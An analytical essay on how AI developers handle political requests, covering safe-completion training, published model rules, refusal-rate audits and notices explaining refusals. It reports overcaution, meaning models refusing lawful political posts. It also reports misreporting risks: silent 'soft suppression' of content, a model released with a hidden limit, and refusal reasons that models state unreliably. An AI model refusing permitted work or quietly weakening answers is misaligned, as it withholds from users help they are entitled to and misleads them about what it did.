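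Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model. It sets a minimum for people who use Claude through a business customer's product, which is that Claude should always tell them what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why. The pupil would then at least know to look elsewhere.

### Answering the safe part

Some requests mix acceptable and unacceptable material. Suppose the user wants his post to also say that the owner of a named Chinese restaurant brought the virus to his town. He has no evidence, and the accusation could ruin the owner or get her attacked. A model that can only comply or refuse must either write the accusation or refuse to write any of the post.

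OpenAI's alternative is "safe completion", which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based on the prompt. OpenAI now scores the answer itself, once for safety and once for helpfulness, and multiplies the two scores, so an answer does well only if both are high. The invented figures below show how this works for the post about the restaurant.

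| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole post, with the accusation | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| The post without the accusation | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the model learns to write the post and omit the accusation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company changed the Model Spec on 12 September 2025 to match this method. The company said it did so because the method should make answers near a safety boundary more helpful and transparent.

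The product of the two scores doesn't guarantee transparency, though. In the example, the post gets 0.80 whether or not the model tells the user that it has dropped the accusation, unless the graders also reward openness. If they don't, safe completion could teach soft suppression, especially since users tend to prefer a vague answer to an honest refusal. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may help with part of a task, but it should not give a deliberately weaker answer while pretending to do its best, which Anthropic counts as dishonest.

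Safe completion also depends on what the developer calls unsafe. If OpenAI's graders gave the ordinary lab-leak post a low safety score because it is divisive, the model would learn to water it down. The method reduces needless refusals only if the safety score is based on injury rather than controversy.

### What developers have put in writing

Developers' written rules on political topics have mostly become more permissive since early 2025, and the companies have given different reasons.

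In January 2025 OpenAI removed a line about making models "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper but still called objectivity a key goal, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025). On 12 February it revised the Model Spec to promise users freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions", a change that OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes to outside feedback and the company's own research. The ban on targeted political manipulation stayed at the top level, where neither businesses nor users could lift it, according to the summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

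In March 2026 OpenAI said it doesn't want its models to judge instructions by their own idea of what is good for society. A model that refused the lab-leak post because it might divide people would be doing that. In August the company added guidance on false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to requests that treat a leak as proven.

OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to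 understand, choose and act for themselves. This value favours helping a user with a post, though honesty is a reason to correct errors in it.

Objectivity remains the default. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, reports that users and businesses may explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what they would like. If a user once mentioned voting Republican, the model should not tilt its next answer about the virus's origin towards a leak. If the user asks for the case for a leak, the model may give it. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the new version of the guidelines.

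In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The lab-leak post is moderately difficult because honesty and human agency conflict, and five values don't settle which should prevail.

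Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be reticent because, like a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, it serves people with opposing politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It should also be willing to make the strongest case for a view it doesn't hold, in words that the view's supporters would accept. Anthropic adds that this doesn't excuse false balance, and that Claude should speak plainly where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the earth. The evidence on the virus's origin is unclear, so Claude should write the post without giving its own verdict.

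Written rules don't guarantee conduct, as Anthropic showed five months later when it released Fable 5 with a hidden limit on some requests.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that the model declined fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and that Llama 4 refused one side but not the other less than 1% of the time. Meta explained that leading models had leaned left because of the text available on the internet, and that it wanted Llama to be able to explain both sides of a dispute.

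Those figures are for Meta's own set of questions, which are easier than requests for flyers. A user who had read only Meta's report would be surprised that Llama 4 Maverick refused to write a flyer about Xi Jinping.

xAI gives Grok's users a lot of control in principle. The Oversight Board quotes its aim to "maximize" that control and suggests that some companies see compliance as respect for users' agency. But the system prompt that xAI gave Grok in July 2025 also told it that it could ignore a user who demanded a partisan answer to a subjective political question, and give a non-partisan one instead. xAI presented this as truth-seeking. Read broadly, the instruction would let Grok replace the lab-leak post with a balanced summary, although in practice Grok 4 wrote every post that auditors requested the following month.

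In its published approach to the Gemini app, Google says Gemini will give several points of view on divisive topics unless the user asks for a specific one. Google presents this as a way to let users direct the tool while Gemini avoids taking sides. The exception would cover the lab-leak post, but Google's older ban on "the insulting of others" still applies and could prohibit a post that mocked Chinese officials. The Board found no public announcement that Google trains Gemini to be even-handed as Anthropic says it trains Claude, though Gemini 3 Flash also tended to decline requests for political opinions.

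### Do fewer refusals mean more harm?

Refusals of political requests have fallen since 2024, but the audits that found this didn't test whether the same models had also become more likely to give harmful answers. Meta's figures have the same gap, so a model that never refused anything would score 0%, a better result than Llama 4's.

In a more direct comparison, OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 gave safer and more helpful answers than o3, an earlier model trained to either comply or refuse, and that GPT-5's remaining mistakes were less severe. The gain was largest for dual-use requests, such as chemistry questions that either a student or a bomber might ask. A controlled experiment comparing the two models' training methods had similar results. This is good evidence that a developer can reduce refusals and harm at the same time, but OpenAI was testing its own method and did not test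 it on political posts.

The Oversight Board's study included requests that involved violence, which allows a rough comparison across companies. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and poem criticising a government, but they refused only 72% and 73% of the requests involving violence, while each of the other eight models refused more than 90%. There seems to be a trade-off between allowing criticism of governments and refusing requests that involve violence.

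However, Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests for flyers and poems about permissive countries and still refused 91% of the violent requests. DeepSeek-R1 refused 4% of the flyers and poems and more than 97% of the violent requests. A model can therefore write nearly all the lawful criticism of a government such as Britain's and still refuse nearly everything violent. Neither model was as willing to criticise restrictive governments, so no model in the study was fully open to criticising both kinds of government while refusing more than 90% of violent requests. The study tested only ten models from six companies, so this could be chance.

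Some of the violent answers may not have been harmful. One of the two requests asked for theoretical justifications for violence against an authority, and Gemini 3 Flash answered it 46% of the time, citing arguments such as the right to revolution and just war theory. A student of the American Revolution needs to know those arguments. Grok 4 Fast was more willing to write satire that depicted or endorsed violence against leaders, and did so 35% of the time. Counting both kinds of answer as failures would overstate the harm from openness, but some of that harm would be missed if neither were counted.

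The trade-off is hardest to avoid when two people with different purposes send the same words. Someone who asks for fifty lab-leak posts in fifty different voices may be a novelist or may run fake accounts. Improving the classifier doesn't help if the request is its only evidence. The developer has to accept some fake posts, turn away some novelists, or use other evidence, such as how many posts the account has produced that week.

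It can also arise when a developer loosens a model's restrictions with a broad instruction. Telling a model to be less afraid of giving offence may affect its answers on many subjects, as xAI discovered with Grok in July 2025. A narrower instruction to write civil, accurate posts for either side of a lawful dispute carries less risk because it doesn't address tone or insulting people.

To test a political rule properly, a developer would change only that rule in one model. Using the same judge before and after the change, the developer would measure how often the model refuses lawful posts and how often it complies with clearly harmful requests. Any large developer could do this in a day, and publishing the result would answer both critics who think openness is reckless and those who think safety is an excuse for suppressing lawful content.

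### Telling users which rule applied

When a chatbot refuses, the developer can at least explain why. The Oversight Board wants a clear and specific notice whenever a law, a company policy, a formal government request or informal government pressure leads to a refusal or influences an answer. The notice should identify the country and the restriction. A user in Sydney who asks for a flyer about the King of Thailand might then read that the model is applying Thailand's law on insulting the monarch, instead of "I can't help with that".

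Social media offers a precedent. The Oversight Board had earlier recommended that Meta tell users whether it removed their posts under its own rules or because a government asked. The Board reports that Meta did so in 2024 and published evidence that the notices had reached users.

Naming the rule behind a refusal is harder for chatbots because a trained refusal usually leaves no record of one. When Meta removes a post, by contrast, a person or program has applied a particular rule, and the removal is recorded. When Gemini 3 Pro cites Thai law, Google may not have told it to, and the Board warns that the reasons models give are unreliable. If a developer simply trained its model to name a rule with every refusal, the model would probably name one every time, even when it was the wrong one.

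The developer could attach reliable notices to the parts of the system that do keep records, such as a classifier or a block on users in one country. For trained refusals, an honest notice would say that the cause is uncertain and link to the developer's published rules. If none of those rules forbids the request, the user has good grounds to report a mistake. The developer can also reduce the number of refusals it has to explain by removing restrictions that a model has picked up by accident. The Board wants companies to look for these at every stage, from choosing the training text to testing the product.

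The Board's second proposal is that developers publicly report what governments ask of them. Meta, Google and X already publish some information about government requests to remove posts. A report on a model would cover every stage of the model's development and use, because an official who wants less criticism could ask a developer to drop certain newspapers from the training text, change the instructions to raters, or alter the model during a pre-release review. A report that only counted removed posts would miss all of these requests. A useful entry would give the country, the date, any legal basis, what the government wanted and what the company changed.

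The Board says companies should also publish their policy on demands that conflict with human rights law before any such demand arrives. A developer that has promised to report these demands can tell an official that the public will hear about this one, which may be enough to make the official withdraw it. Reporting works less well against informal pressure, because a company that quietly adjusts its model after a minister's phone call has little reason to disclose the call. Some governments also forbid companies to disclose their demands. Outside audits would still be necessary to catch what the reports leave out.

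OpenAI has accepted part of this. In the October 2025 Model Spec, it promises to be transparent about important rules and the reasons for them, and more transparent when it adapts a model's behaviour to local law, especially where human rights are at stake. But the promise covers only OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require it. The Board proposes that developers give those businesses standard documentation of a model's restrictions, so that a bank or a newspaper knows what its chatbot won't write before its customers find out.

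xAI went further on one point in May 2025. After blaming Grok's "white genocide" replies on an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the company began publishing Grok's system prompts, saying that it wanted to strengthen users' trust. Outsiders could then read the instruction about politically incorrect claims when xAI added it that July. Other developers could do the same without waiting for a law that requires it.
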